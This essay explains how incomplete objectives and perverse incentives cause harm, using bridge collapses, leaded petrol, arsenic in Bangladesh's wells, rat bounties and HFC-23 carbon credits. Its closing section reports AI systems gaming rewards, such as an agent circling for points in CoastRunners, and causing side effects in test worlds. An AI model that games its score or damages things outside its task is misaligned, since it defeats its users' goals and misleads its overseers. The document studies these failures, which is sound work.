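At first the town has too many boiler inspectors. Moving a little time from boilers to roads gains 0.5 in value per unit and loses only 0.16, so a manager who tries to raise the score makes the town better off. At (4, 4, 4), the gain and the loss are both 0.25. At (5, 5, 2), moving more time to roads gains 0.22 per unit and loses 0.35, but the score includes only the gain, so the manager keeps moving time until nobody inspects boilers.

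From the first row to the second, the score and the true value rise together. Anyone who checked the score against the town's real condition during this period would conclude that the score worked well.

An incomplete objective can be useful for a long time if nobody pursues it to the limit. True value stays above its starting level of 5.16 until boiler inspections have fallen below about 0.08 units, so a manager who stopped at (5, 5, 2) would have gone too far but still done the town a lot of good. Value drops suddenly at the end because the square root is very steep near zero, and another formula could spread the loss more evenly.

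### What the theorem needs, and what it should need

Neth accepts the model but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. He uses a world with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone yields about 4.25 happiness and no beauty. If the world started at (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether maximizing the proxy makes this world worse. The theorem guarantees harm only when the features' minimum values are low enough, and here the loss is limited because beauty can't fall below zero.

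Compactness also excludes cases where a proxy clearly fails. It can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, because every feasible state then has utility above some low enough u, and the feasible states extend without limit once the floors are set aside. Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that lies between 0 and 1. Compactness fails for this function, even though it ranks all the states in the same order and maximizing happiness still leads to the same corner with no beauty.

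Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the floor requirement, so the objection about floors limits where their theorem applies but doesn't refute it. The objection about bounded utility is more serious, because a condition for harm shouldn't depend on which numbers someone assigns to the same ranking of outcomes.

Neth prefers two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that, in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one feature that the proxy omits is above its floor. If this holds, maximizing the proxy can't produce the best world. Actual Balance is stronger. It requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's state. If this holds, maximizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

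The town meets both conditions. Its best split, (4, 4, 4), includes boiler inspections. Without inspections, it can reach at most 4.90, less than the 5.16 it started with. But Actual Balance would fail if the town had started at (0.5, 0.5, 11), where true value is 4.73. The town would then have gained by maximizing the score, though it would still have ended well short of 6.

Actual Balance is also easier to use, because it needs only a ranking of outcomes and no formula for utility. A designer can imagine the omitted thing gone entirely and ask whether the best possible performance on everything else would make up for it. It probably would not make up for the loss of boiler inspections, but the designer can check this only after thinking of boilers.

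Neth acknowledges that these results concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm will occur. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the proxy becomes safe in the model if the robot must hold every omitted attribute constant, which is the idea behind impact penalties. The model covers only dangers whose prevention takes resources that could otherwise raise the score, so it describes some engineering disasters well and others poorly.

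### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fits the model closely, because its designers saved money by removing the stiffness that would have protected it. From the beginning, the main question was whether tolls could pay for the bridge. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the state engineer Clark Eldridge drew up a conventional design in 1938, estimated to cost $11 million. Eldridge later said that consultants from the east, meaning the New York engineer Leon Moisseiff, told the federal authorities that a bridge could be built for much less. The authorities awarded $6.4 million and required the state to hire outside designers.

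Moisseiff got the job. Eldridge had planned to support the deck with a 25-foot-deep truss, an open steel framework. Moisseiff used solid girders only 8 feet deep. The state's engineers called his plan "fundamentally unsound" and complained that he had made the bridge lighter and narrower than any before it to save money. According to the forensic engineer Brady in *the 30 year failure cycle*, the main span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. The deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 in New York. Brady adds that Moisseiff liked slender bridges for their looks, so he wasn't only trying to cut costs.

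The designers built the bridge to withstand a wind of 120 miles per hour, which they expected to push the deck 20 feet sideways, but it fell on 7 November 1940 in a wind of 42 miles per hour. The federal board that investigated, whose conclusions the engineer Griggs (2022) reprints, found that the bridge could safely resist every static (steady) force that engineers usually considered, including wind, and that it failed because wind made it oscillate too much. The accepted calculations left out how moving air can shake a flexible deck, and the board warned that rules for static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces".

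That morning the deck was rising and falling in waves 38 times a minute. The motion then slowed to 12 cycles a minute and became a twist, which tipped the roadway 45 degrees one way and then the other. Most of the main span fell into the water shortly after 11 o'clock. The usual explanation is torsional flutter, in which a deck's twisting changes the airflow around it, and the changed airflow twists it further. Engineers still disagree about the details, but Griggs points out that every theory includes the same factors, a span that was long, shallow, narrow and light. Most of these features also made the bridge cheap.

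A bridge with the same price and appearance that stayed still in the wind would have suited the designers and lenders just as well, so the oscillation was an omitted hazard and not a perverse incentive. WSDOT reports that leading engineers who have studied Eldridge's design believe a bridge built to it would still be standing.

Designers missed the danger partly because earlier designers had dealt with it so well. Wind destroyed several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling made the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 stiff and heavy to resist it. The last major suspension bridge failure before Tacoma was in 1889. By the 1930s, according to WSDOT, the leading designers believed that heavy traffic and poor workmanship had caused the old collapses, and that stiffening trusses had almost nothing to do with wind. They took decades of safe bridges as evidence that they could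 reduce the stiffness, even though it was a large part of what had kept those bridges safe.

Workers noticed the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge bouncing in May 1940, two months before it opened. The deck sometimes moved in waves 2 or 3 feet high in a wind of only 3 or 4 miles per hour, and people drove for miles to ride on it. The owners tried several ways to reduce the motion, but according to Griggs, nobody believed that the bridge was unsafe. The accepted test of a safe bridge didn't include this motion. By the measure that had decided its design, the bridge was doing very well. Traffic was more than three times the forecast, and the toll authority was able to cut its prices.

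### Factors that used to be minor

In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents and found that several types of bridge had failed in a similar way. In Brady's summary of their argument, the engineers had provided all the strength that accepted practice required, but had unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". Some factor had little effect on strength or stability in early bridges of each type, but as designers built larger ones, it "became of primary importance and led to failure".

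In the model, losing some of a factor does more harm when less of it remains, so a factor can be unimportant for decades and then suddenly matter. When the town has 10 units of boiler inspection, losing a little does harm at a rate of 0.16 per unit. When it has a quarter of a unit left, the rate is 1, more than six times as high. Likewise, removing some stiffness from a very stiff bridge does almost no harm, and each successful design makes the next reduction look safe.

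The Dee Bridge in Britain, which collapsed in 1847, shows how past success can persuade even a sceptic. Its builders joined cast-iron beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a reserve of strength, but the ties put extra loads on the beams. According to the engineer and historian Henry Petroski (American Scientist, 2004), the government inspector who passed the bridge the year before it collapsed was opposed to this kind of construction, but virtually admitted that he approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The Dee Bridge was the longest of its type, at almost 100 feet.

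Two footbridges show why a test can miss the same kind of problem. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the frequency of their footsteps. Designers had left this force out of their calculations for years without trouble, but the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London naturally swayed at close to that frequency. Once the bridges began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the bridges sway more. The London bridge opened in June 2000 and closed three days later. Before the Paris bridge opened in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal dangerous vibrations, but it still swayed on opening day. Because the dancers followed a set beat, the test didn't reproduce the way a crowd adjusts its steps to a moving floor.

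Sibly and Walker also noticed that their main examples came about 30 years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and around 1970. They offered this only as a point for discussion, and it deserves no more than that, because a cycle is easy to confirm if one can decide afterwards which failures belong to it. Petroski expected the next failure around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables fixed directly to its towers. No such bridge collapsed, and he counted the two footbridges instead, although neither fell down.

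The finding about minor factors is better supported, though not equally well for every bridge. The Tay Bridge in Scotland, which fell in 1879, was the longest in the world, but Petroski notes that none of its spans was longer than engineers were used to. Its designer had assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what the bridge may have met that night, and a recent study of photographs suggests that loose joints and metal fatigue also played a part. These causes look more like bad design and workmanship than a factor that grew with scale. The pattern also comes from a handful of famous collapses, so we can't tell from it how often designers extend a successful type without trouble.

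### Leaded petrol

Engineers judged leaded petrol by how smoothly engines ran. This measure left out what the lead did to people, so they had no warning like the wobble a bridge may give before it falls.

According to *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the problem with leaded petrol. Selling it to the public was, in effect, that test. The essay adds that lead makes people less intelligent and more aggressive, which is much harder to notice than deaths. Nobody can tell how clever a particular person would have been without lead.

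The essay uses leaded petrol only as a brief historical analogy, and it may make the engineers sound more innocent than they were. People had known for centuries that lead was a poison. A short engine test couldn't show the effect of small doses spread across a whole population. Not knowing that effect is different from never having heard of the danger, and a designer could have learned more about it by asking where the lead would go.

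Success made things worse in different ways for the bridge and for petrol. Moisseiff lowered the bridge's price by using up its stiffness. The harm from petrol grew with sales because every extra litre put more lead in the air, even though the companies diverted no resources from public health to make engines run more smoothly. Pursuing an objective can therefore worsen an omitted danger even without drawing on a shared budget, if each unit of success adds to the danger.

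### The tube wells of Bangladesh

The wells of Bangladesh are the clearest example of a harm that grew as a project succeeded. Many people there used to drink from stagnant ponds, and bacteria in the water gave infants and children acute and sometimes fatal stomach and bowel diseases. In the 1970s the United Nations Children's Fund (UNICEF) began working with the government to install tube wells, which are pipes about 5 centimetres wide, usually less than 200 metres deep, with a hand pump on top. Private companies later installed millions more.

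The programme sensibly measured its success by how many people had access to a safe source of water. Groundwater was presumably free of the bacteria in the ponds, so a tube well counted as safe. But some of the groundwater contained natural arsenic. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, 2000) called the result the largest poisoning of a population in history.

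Estimates of how many people were affected depend on what one counts. Bangladesh then had about 125 million people, of whom 35 to 77 million lived in regions where some wells were contaminated, though not all of them were drinking arsenic. In 1998 the British Geological Survey tested 2,022 water samples from 41 districts and found that 35% contained more than 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre, the country's legal limit. It estimated that about 21 million people were drinking water above that limit, and the number roughly doubles under the World Health Organization's stricter guideline of 10 micrograms. In *An interview with Mahmuder Rahman*, published in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization in 2008, Rahman cited a government estimate that 30 million people were still drinking water above the legal limit. The two estimates may not be comparable, so they don't prove that the number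 had grown.

The doses were large enough to kill. Smith and colleagues cite evidence from other countries that about 1 in 10 people who drink water with 500 micrograms of arsenic per litre over a long period may eventually die of the resulting cancers.

Nobody tested the wells for arsenic because standard water tests didn't include it, and engineers at the time didn't recognise it as a problem in water supplies. The harm was also slow to appear. Skin damage typically appears about 10 years after a person starts drinking contaminated water, so a village could have used a contaminated well for most of a decade and seen only the benefits. Skin cancer usually takes more than 20 years, and in one region of Chile, deaths from arsenic kept rising for 40 years after the heaviest exposure began.

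People outside the programme discovered the arsenic. In 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, saw patients with unusual patches and hard growths on their skin. He and his colleagues ruled out other causes, analysed the patients' water and found arsenic. The first patients came from the Indian state of West Bengal, but by 1987 several had come from Bangladesh. Tests confirmed arsenic in Bangladeshi wells in 1993. In 1997 UNICEF stated in its report on Bangladesh that it had already passed its goal of giving 80% of the population access to "safe" drinking water by 2000, a goal towards which contaminated wells counted as much as clean ones.

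Even when people were looking for arsenic poisoning, the amount they found depended on their method. A government project surveyed 200 villages with known contamination and recorded skin damage in 1,802 of 469,424 people, or about 0.4%. In a more detailed study of four villages with contaminated wells, researchers interviewed and examined 1,481 adults and found skin damage in 430, or 29%. The four villages may have been worse affected, and children are less likely to show damage, but a difference this large suggests the quick government survey missed many cases.

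Arsenic in the wells resembles lead in petrol on the two tests for sorting bad objectives. The arsenic was in the ground regardless of the objective, but people drank so much of it because the programme put in wells. The poison didn't help anyone meet the 80% goal, which a country with clean groundwater would have reached just as easily. The problem got worse because the programme worked. People in Bangladesh had used tube wells since the 1940s, but Smith and colleagues say the problem emerged because the number of wells had grown rapidly over the previous 20 years.

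The wells may still have done more good than harm, because pond water had also been killing people, and much faster. Anyone repairing the programme therefore had to avoid the opposite mistake. Someone who leaves a contaminated well for an untreated pond avoids arsenic but is exposed to bacteria again. If officials judged the repair only by how many people had stopped drinking arsenic, they would overlook the disease that the wells were meant to prevent. Smith and colleagues therefore recommended surface water only if it was filtered and chlorinated first. They also suggested wells deeper than 200 metres, but warned that careless drilling could let in arsenic from the shallower water above.

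They also raised a problem with judging the repair by quick results. The risk of disease depends on the total arsenic a person drinks over the years. Suppose a cheap treatment halves the arsenic in a village's water for two years, but the effort delays a clean supply by one year. The treatment spares the villagers one year's worth of arsenic, but they drink that same amount during the delay. A report written during those two years would show a 50% improvement, although the villagers would end up no better off.

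### China's sparrow campaign

In the petrol and well water cases, achieving the objective spread a poison. A campaign can also do harm by removing something that was keeping a danger in check. In 1958 the Chinese government told its citizens to wipe out rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Sparrows were on the list because they eat grain, but they also eat insects that damage crops. People killed sparrows in enormous numbers, and in many places insects multiplied.

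The count of dead sparrows did not include the damage done by insects once the birds were gone. Nobody was rewarded for that damage, since the count would have been just as high without it. The problem also couldn't show up in early results, because dead birds pile up within days, while insects take at least a season to multiply and reach the crops. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests. By then China was in a famine with several other causes, including the forced reorganisation of farming and the state's seizure of grain, so it is difficult to say how much of the hunger was due to the loss of the birds.

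## How does an objective create harm of its own?

With a perverse incentive, somebody gains from the harm, unlike in China's sparrow campaign, where nobody gained from the insects that ate the crops. The designer usually wants a state of affairs, such as a city with few rats, but pays for an activity or a measurement, such as the number of dead rats that people hand in. The payment is the same wherever the rats came from. The cheapest way to earn it is therefore to breed more rats if that costs less than catching them, or to falsify the count with fake dead rats if that costs even less.

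Suppose a city pays 10 coins for each dead rat, and raising a rat costs 6. While wild rats are plentiful, a hunter spends only 3 coins' worth of time on each catch, so hunting is more profitable than breeding. As hunters reduce the wild population, each catch takes longer, and once it takes more than 6 coins' worth of time, breeding becomes more profitable. The incentive to breed therefore grows as hunting succeeds. Breeders can also supply as many rats as the city will pay for, even after hunters run short of wild ones.

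In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr collected rewards that work against their stated purpose, including those given to orphanage directors. The public hoped that orphanages would place children in good homes, but a director's budget, staff and prestige depended largely on how many children lived there. This gave directors a reason to make adoption difficult. The case passes the score test for a perverse incentive, because a director who couldn't prevent adoptions would have had a smaller budget.

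Some of Kerr's other cases are omissions. Universities hope for good teaching but promote professors mainly for research. A professor who neglects lectures has more time for research, but the bad lectures themselves don't help the professor get promoted. The professor would publish just as much if the lectures stayed good without preparation. Teaching suffers for the same reason boiler inspections do in a town that scores only its roads and buses.

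Kerr suggested several reasons why people set up such rewards. They like simple criteria that look objective, they reward whatever is easy to see, and they sometimes care more about whether a reward is fair than about what it encourages. He also listed hypocrisy, since some people publicly deplore a behaviour that gives them what they want.

### Three ways to earn the payment

Someone can exploit a badly chosen reward by producing the problem, by corrupting the measurement or by selecting easy cases.

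The rat breeder produces the problem, as does a cleaning robot that spills things to mop them up. Corrupting the measurement changes only the number and leaves the problem as it was. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes test scores. The pupils learn nothing more, and the scores become less useful for identifying which pupils need help. Carmakers that cheat on emissions tests and workers who hide injuries to protect a bonus also corrupt the measurement.

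Staff can select easy cases without lying or creating a new problem. Suppose a job centre can help 20 people a month and earns a fee for each client who finds work. Of the people who apply, 20 would find work without any help. Another 20 would not, but 10 of them would if the centre helped. If the staff choose the first group, they record 20 successes, though all 20 people would have found work anyway. Helping the second group would get 10 more people into work, but the staff would record only half as many successes.

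Carbon credits are a real example. A company can earn credits by cutting its greenhouse gas emissions below what they would otherwise have been, then sell them to someone who has to meet an emissions target. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) examined 30 Ukrainian projects to repair or extend gas networks. The projects had started between 2003 and 2006, but most of them didn't receive an official letter of endorsement until 2012. Kollmuss and colleagues consider it very unlikely that anyone had the credits in mind when deciding to do the work. The scheme, which was meant to pay for extra reductions, attracted people who had already cut their emissions.

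In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects, all three routes are adversarial when the person who exploits the measure is separate from the person who set it. Producing the problem also works causally. Let M be the number of dead rats handed in, G the number of wild rats removed and Y the number of bred rats, so that

M = G + Y

The city assumes that Y is zero, and the breeder raises M by raising Y. Corrupting the measurement is also causal but more direct, because the cheat sets M without touching the wild rats or breeding any. If the teacher who changes the scores is also the person who relies on them, the effect is only causal, because nobody is exploiting anybody else. Selecting easy cases picks out existing cases in which the measure looks better than the truth, without changing any cause. This fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect.

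### Rats in Hanoi, cobras in Delhi

The historian Michael Vann found a well-documented bounty of this kind in French colonial archives and described it in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). The French had built sewers under their part of Hanoi, and rats thrived there. In 1902, worried about plague, the administration hired Vietnamese workers to kill the rats in the sewers. The workers killed thousands a day, and on one day in June more than 20,000, but the supply of rats seemed endless. The administration then offered the public one cent per rat. Officials didn't want to deal with heaps of carcasses, so a hunter only had to hand in the tail.

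Tails arrived in large numbers, but officials then began to notice live rats without them. People were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats, which could then produce more rats with tails. Health inspectors also found people raising rats on the outskirts of the city, and the administration ended the bounty.

Hanoi's hunters used two of the three routes. The people who cut off tails and released the rats corrupted the measurement, because a tail was no longer good evidence of a dead rat. The farmers produced the problem by breeding more rats. Officials might have stopped the releases by demanding whole carcasses, but the farms would have earned just as much. Vann's evidence comes mostly from the colonial administration, and it doesn't establish how many of the tails came from farms or whether Hanoi ended up with more rats than it would have had without the bounty.

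In the more famous story, people in Delhi breed cobras to collect a British bounty and release them when the payments stop. This story has much weaker support. The German economist Horst Siebert popularised it in *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), and the usual versions give no date, official's name or document from the time. British authorities in India did pay for dead snakes in the nineteenth century, so the bounty is plausible. The breeding, the release and the claim that Delhi was left with more cobras than before are doubtful, and Manheim and Garrabrant call the story "supposed". It illustrates the mechanism clearly but isn't evidence of how often the mechanism operates.

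### One tonne of refrigerant

Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 offer much better evidence than either bounty, because the factories had to report their output and waste. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as PTFE. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas, but it isn't toxic and has few uses, so factories used to release most of it into the air.

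The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate agreement, set emission limits for industrialised countries. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), they could meet part of their obligations by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another gas, kept out of the air. An HCFC-22 factory could earn credits by burning its HFC-23.

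*Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005), a technical paper by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), calculated what this was worth per tonne of refrigerant.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By-product, at a waste rate of 2.9% | 1,000 kg × 0.029 | 29 kg of HFC-23 |
| Warming effect over 100 years | 29 kg × 11,700 | about 339 tonnes of CO₂ |
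| Credits, less emissions from burning the gas | | about 335 |
| Income at $5 a credit | 335 × $5 | $1,675 |
| Cost of destruction at $6 per kg | 29 kg × $6 | about $175 |
| Net income | $1,675 − $175 | $1,500 |

The refrigerant sold for $1,000 to $2,000 a tonne. At $5 a credit, the waste gas was worth about as much as the refrigerant, and at $10 it brought in a net $3,175, more than the refrigerant's highest price. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, credit prices later peaked above €24 in 2008, while destroying the waste gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

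A factory could increase its credit income by making more refrigerant or by making it more wastefully. Raising the waste rate by one percentage point produces another 10 kg of HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant. If the rules credited all of it, the extra HFC-23 would earn 117 credits, worth $585 at $5 each, and cost about $60 to burn, so credits could make it profitable to run the process badly. Without credits, a factory has reason to keep its waste rate low, because it then loses less fluorine, as a panel of technical advisers to the CDM pointed out in a note published by UNFCCC.

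*Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) explains that although the factories burned the extra gas, the damage occurs when the buyer of a credit emits more. Suppose a factory would release 20 tonnes of HFC-23 a year without the scheme. With credits available, it makes 30 tonnes and burns all of them. This keeps 20 tonnes out of the air, but the credits allow buyers to emit the equivalent of 30. The difference is 10 tonnes of HFC-23, equivalent to 117,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the factory had kept making 20 tonnes, the emissions allowed by the credits would have matched the emissions prevented.

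The existence test distinguishes the original 20 tonnes of HFC-23 from the extra 10. Factories were releasing the gas long before anyone paid them to burn it, so the original 20 tonnes were a danger with or without credits, while the extra 10 exist only because of the credits. The score test also picks out the extra gas, since a factory unable to make it would earn credits on 20 tonnes instead of 30.

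### What the factories did

The CDM's Executive Board, which approved projects and issued credits, saw the problem early. It approved a method for crediting HFC-23 in July 2003, suspended it in September 2004 and agreed to revise it that December. From then on, only existing production capacity qualified. The Board also based each factory's credit limit on its highest past annual refrigerant output multiplied by its lowest past waste rate, which it capped at 3%.

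These limits stopped factories from earning more credits than their past performance implied, but a factory that learned to produce less waste than before would lose credits. Factories also had some room to manipulate the records used to set the limits. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, note that the scheme became public in 2003, while the Board used records up to 2004. They cite earlier evidence that some factories had increased their output or waste during that time.

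CDM Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request for stricter rules from a group that monitored the scheme, draws on 163 reports from the factories. Before the scheme, waste rates ranged from 1.64% to 5.44%. Once factories could earn credits, most ran at or just above the highest rate eligible for credits. That pattern is hard to explain by chance, because random variation would have put many factories below that rate.

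Two factories used up their year's allowance early, so for a period extra waste earned them nothing. Both ran at much lower waste rates during that period, and one reached 1.1%. Another factory, in China, made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, then cut production or shut down. It started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. CDM Watch also reports that the Chinese price of HCFC-22 fell from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne in 2008, even though raw materials had become more expensive. One would expect this if factories were making refrigerant partly for its waste, although many other things affect prices.

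*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) also found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits, and that the crediting rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. Schneider and CDM Watch both used data from the registered projects, so their findings shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

The evidence about waste rates is limited because only two reports covered a period entirely without credits. The advisory panel also noted that the waste rate depends on how heavily a factory is loaded and on the age of its catalyst, and either might have changed during those periods. Some factories didn't respond to the incentive as expected. For several years, two made less refrigerant than they could have earned credits for, and at three the waste rate moved above and below the limit. Their managers may not have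 noticed the opportunity to profit, or may have declined to take it.

### A natural experiment in Russia

Russia provides a sharper comparison because some factories there dropped the limits partway through. They earned credits under Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets. The projects destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), an even more powerful greenhouse gas used in electrical equipment. Two projects followed the CDM's limits at first, but abandoned them in June 2011 and backdated the change to January 2010.

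Kollmuss and colleagues report that waste of both gases rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011, to levels unprecedented at those factories, and stayed high. The rise came mostly from higher waste rates, not from higher output of useful products. Waste also exceeded historical levels at a third project, which never had any such limits. Kollmuss and colleagues put the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66% to 79% of all credits the projects received for periods without limits.

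The timing is stronger evidence than anything from the CDM, because a change in catalysts or demand would be unlikely to affect several production lines just as the rules changed, but it doesn't establish what the operators did. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, one factory in Perm produced waste SF₆ at 16.9% of its useful output between 2008 and 2010, compared with 2% before it could earn credits. But the SF₆ project at Perm dates from 2011 and 2012 and claimed credits back to 2008, so the high rate predates the project.

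Other figures are hard to reconcile. The SF₆ projects claimed to prevent between 93 and 199 tonnes of emissions a year, but Russia's national inventory had recorded only 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the projects began. Some reports listed more HFC-23 as burned than as produced. Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that the operators increased their waste to earn credits. Some of the waste may instead have existed only in the reports, which would be an example of the second route, corrupting the measurement. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss says the researchers could point to the facts but couldn't prove fraud.

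Oversight was poor. One auditor had confirmed project documents stating that the factories already burned part of their HFC-23 before the scheme, but another later confirmed revised documents stating that they had burned none, which allowed the factories to claim more credits. The Russian government had little reason to object, because the country's industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet collapse that it could easily meet its Kyoto target however many credits it gave away. Yeo reports that host countries issued 97% of Joint Implementation credits without international oversight.

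### How regulators responded

According to CDM Watch (2011), the CDM's advisers investigated the group's complaint and confirmed major loopholes, and the Executive Board suspended the crediting method in 2010. CDM Watch had asked for the creditable waste rate to be lowered to 0.2%. The UNFCCC's *Request to the Meth Panel related to the draft revised methodology AM0001* records that the Board considered 1.0%, with 1.2% for factories that also burned the HFC-23 from production lines outside the scheme. According to Munnings and colleagues, the later version of the rules used 1%.

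A limit of 1% is below the best rate that any of these factories had reported, so no factory could earn more by wasting more per tonne. A factory could still earn more by making more refrigerant, up to its limit on output. Each tonne would bring in about 117 credits, compared with 351 at a waste rate of 3%. At $10 a credit, those 117 credits would be worth $1,170, roughly the price of a tonne of refrigerant. Under CDM Watch's limit of 0.2%, a tonne would have brought in about 23 credits, or $234. CDM Watch calculated that a factory which had already paid for its incinerator would still find it worthwhile to burn the gas at $1 a credit.

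Other governments acted on their own. China put a 65% tax on income from HFC-23 credits in 2005. The tax reduced the incentive but didn't remove it. At $10 a credit, a factory would still have kept more than $1,100 per tonne of refrigerant before paying to burn the gas. New Zealand stopped companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits in December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013.

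In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), a comment on Schneider's article, the economist Raphael Calel doubted that adjusting the limits would be enough. He describes a game between a factory owner and the Board. Suppose a new factory would emit 100 tonnes without an incinerator and 10 tonnes with one, and the owner's next best business would emit 5. The Board would prefer that nobody built the factory, so it threatens to refuse credits. But once the factory is running, refusing credits means 100 tonnes of emissions and granting them means 10, so the Board grants them. The owner can predict this and builds the factory. The Board knows that the project increases emissions and isn't misled by a false baseline, but it rewards the project anyway because refusing would now lead to even more emissions.

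Calel argues that playing the game repeatedly doesn't help, because if owners always build, the Board can do no better than always pay. The Board did somewhat better than this predicts. It kept newer factories out of the scheme, even though many of them were releasing HFC-23, and it suspended the method. The argument applies more easily to factories already in the scheme, whose owners could threaten to release the gas if the credits stopped. Calel and others suggested paying directly for the cost of destroying the gas through an international fund, which would end the bargaining over credits.

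### Did the credits make things worse?

A policy can create a perverse incentive without failing overall. Munnings and colleagues tried to measure the net effect of 12 CDM projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013 by comparing the credits with estimates of what each factory would have released without the scheme. Some credits represented no real reduction. But factories also burned some gas without receiving credits for it, because the limits on credits stayed fixed while refrigerant production grew.

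The result depends heavily on whether the factories would have installed incinerators without the scheme. The low estimate assumes that they all would have done so between 2005 and 2015, so the projects received credits for 7,977 tonnes more HFC-23 than they prevented. The high estimate assumes that none would have, so the projects prevented 34,000 tonnes more than they received credits for. The middle estimate puts unearned credits at 5,926 tonnes and uncredited reductions at 5,941 tonnes, which almost cancel out. Munnings and colleagues consider this the most likely outcome, but it rests on one expert's judgement of how much an individual factory's emissions might rise. They also note that the result may not apply to other kinds of project, because few pollutants are so cheap to destroy that a company will do it for partial credit.

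In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined the claim, which opponents of reform had made for two centuries, that attempts to improve society produce the opposite of what reformers want. He accepted that such reversals happen but doubted that they were as common as people claimed. Governments usually make policy in small, repeated steps, so they can notice a perverse effect and correct it. An unwelcome effect may also cancel only part of a policy's benefit.

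Hirschman's argument suggests that finding a perverse incentive isn't enough to condemn a policy. It doesn't show that perverse incentives are rare, because he was concerned with policies that defeat their own purpose. The cobra story supports his suspicion, since people have repeated it for years with little evidence. The Hanoi case supports his point about correction, because officials noticed the tailless rats and stopped paying. Correction was slower with HFC-23. The Board imposed limits within about 18 months of approving the method but didn't suspend it until 2010. By 2015, the CDM had issued 540 million credits for HFC-23, about a third of its total.

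Russia is a harder case for Hirschman, because repetition leads to correction only if somebody in charge wants the problem fixed. The projects abandoned their limits in 2011, when the CDM's troubles with the same gas were already in the news, but the people with the power to act on the perverse effect suffered little of the harm.

Officials may also foresee a perverse effect and tolerate it. They may think the alternative is worse, care little about the people the effect will hurt, or hope it will be small. The Executive Board had clear warning from UNFCCC's 2005 paper that income from destroying the waste could exceed income from selling the refrigerant, and it went ahead with limits in place. It had a reasonable argument for doing so, because without credits the factories would probably have gone on releasing all their HFC-23. In Russia, the people who removed the limits almost certainly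 knew of the risk, though the record doesn't show what they intended. Kerr's category of hypocrisy may apply to them, but the Hanoi officials seem simply to have been surprised.

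## Which kind of failure do AI systems show?

AI systems show both kinds. Some finish a task but damage something the instructions didn't mention, while others raise their scores by cheating. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often.

AI cases are harder to sort than rat bounties or carbon credits because an AI system usually has several objectives. A user gives it an instruction, a test scores it, and its developers have already trained it with rewards that outsiders seldom see. The existence test and the score test can give different results depending on which objective one examines.

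### Early games and grid worlds

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They wanted it to win races, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The points were a perverse incentive, because circling raised the best score the agent could get, and a reward for finishing first would have given it no reason to circle. The boat also kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but this seems to have been a side effect, since the points came from the targets.

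Other researchers built small artificial worlds to study side effects. AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 DeepMind paper, includes a puzzle in which an agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The shortest route pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can no longer move it. SafeLife, from 2019, rewarded agents for building or clearing patterns on a grid, while the researchers separately measured damage to other patterns. The damage in both was an omitted hazard, because the designers deliberately put something breakable near the task and left it out of the reward. Tasks like these, including many newer tests, can show that a failure is possible, but their designers chose the class of failure in advance.

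### Agents that press on regardless

Recent cases mostly involve agents built on large language models. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and the agent can run commands, edit files or operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. It can therefore do a lot of damage outside the task.

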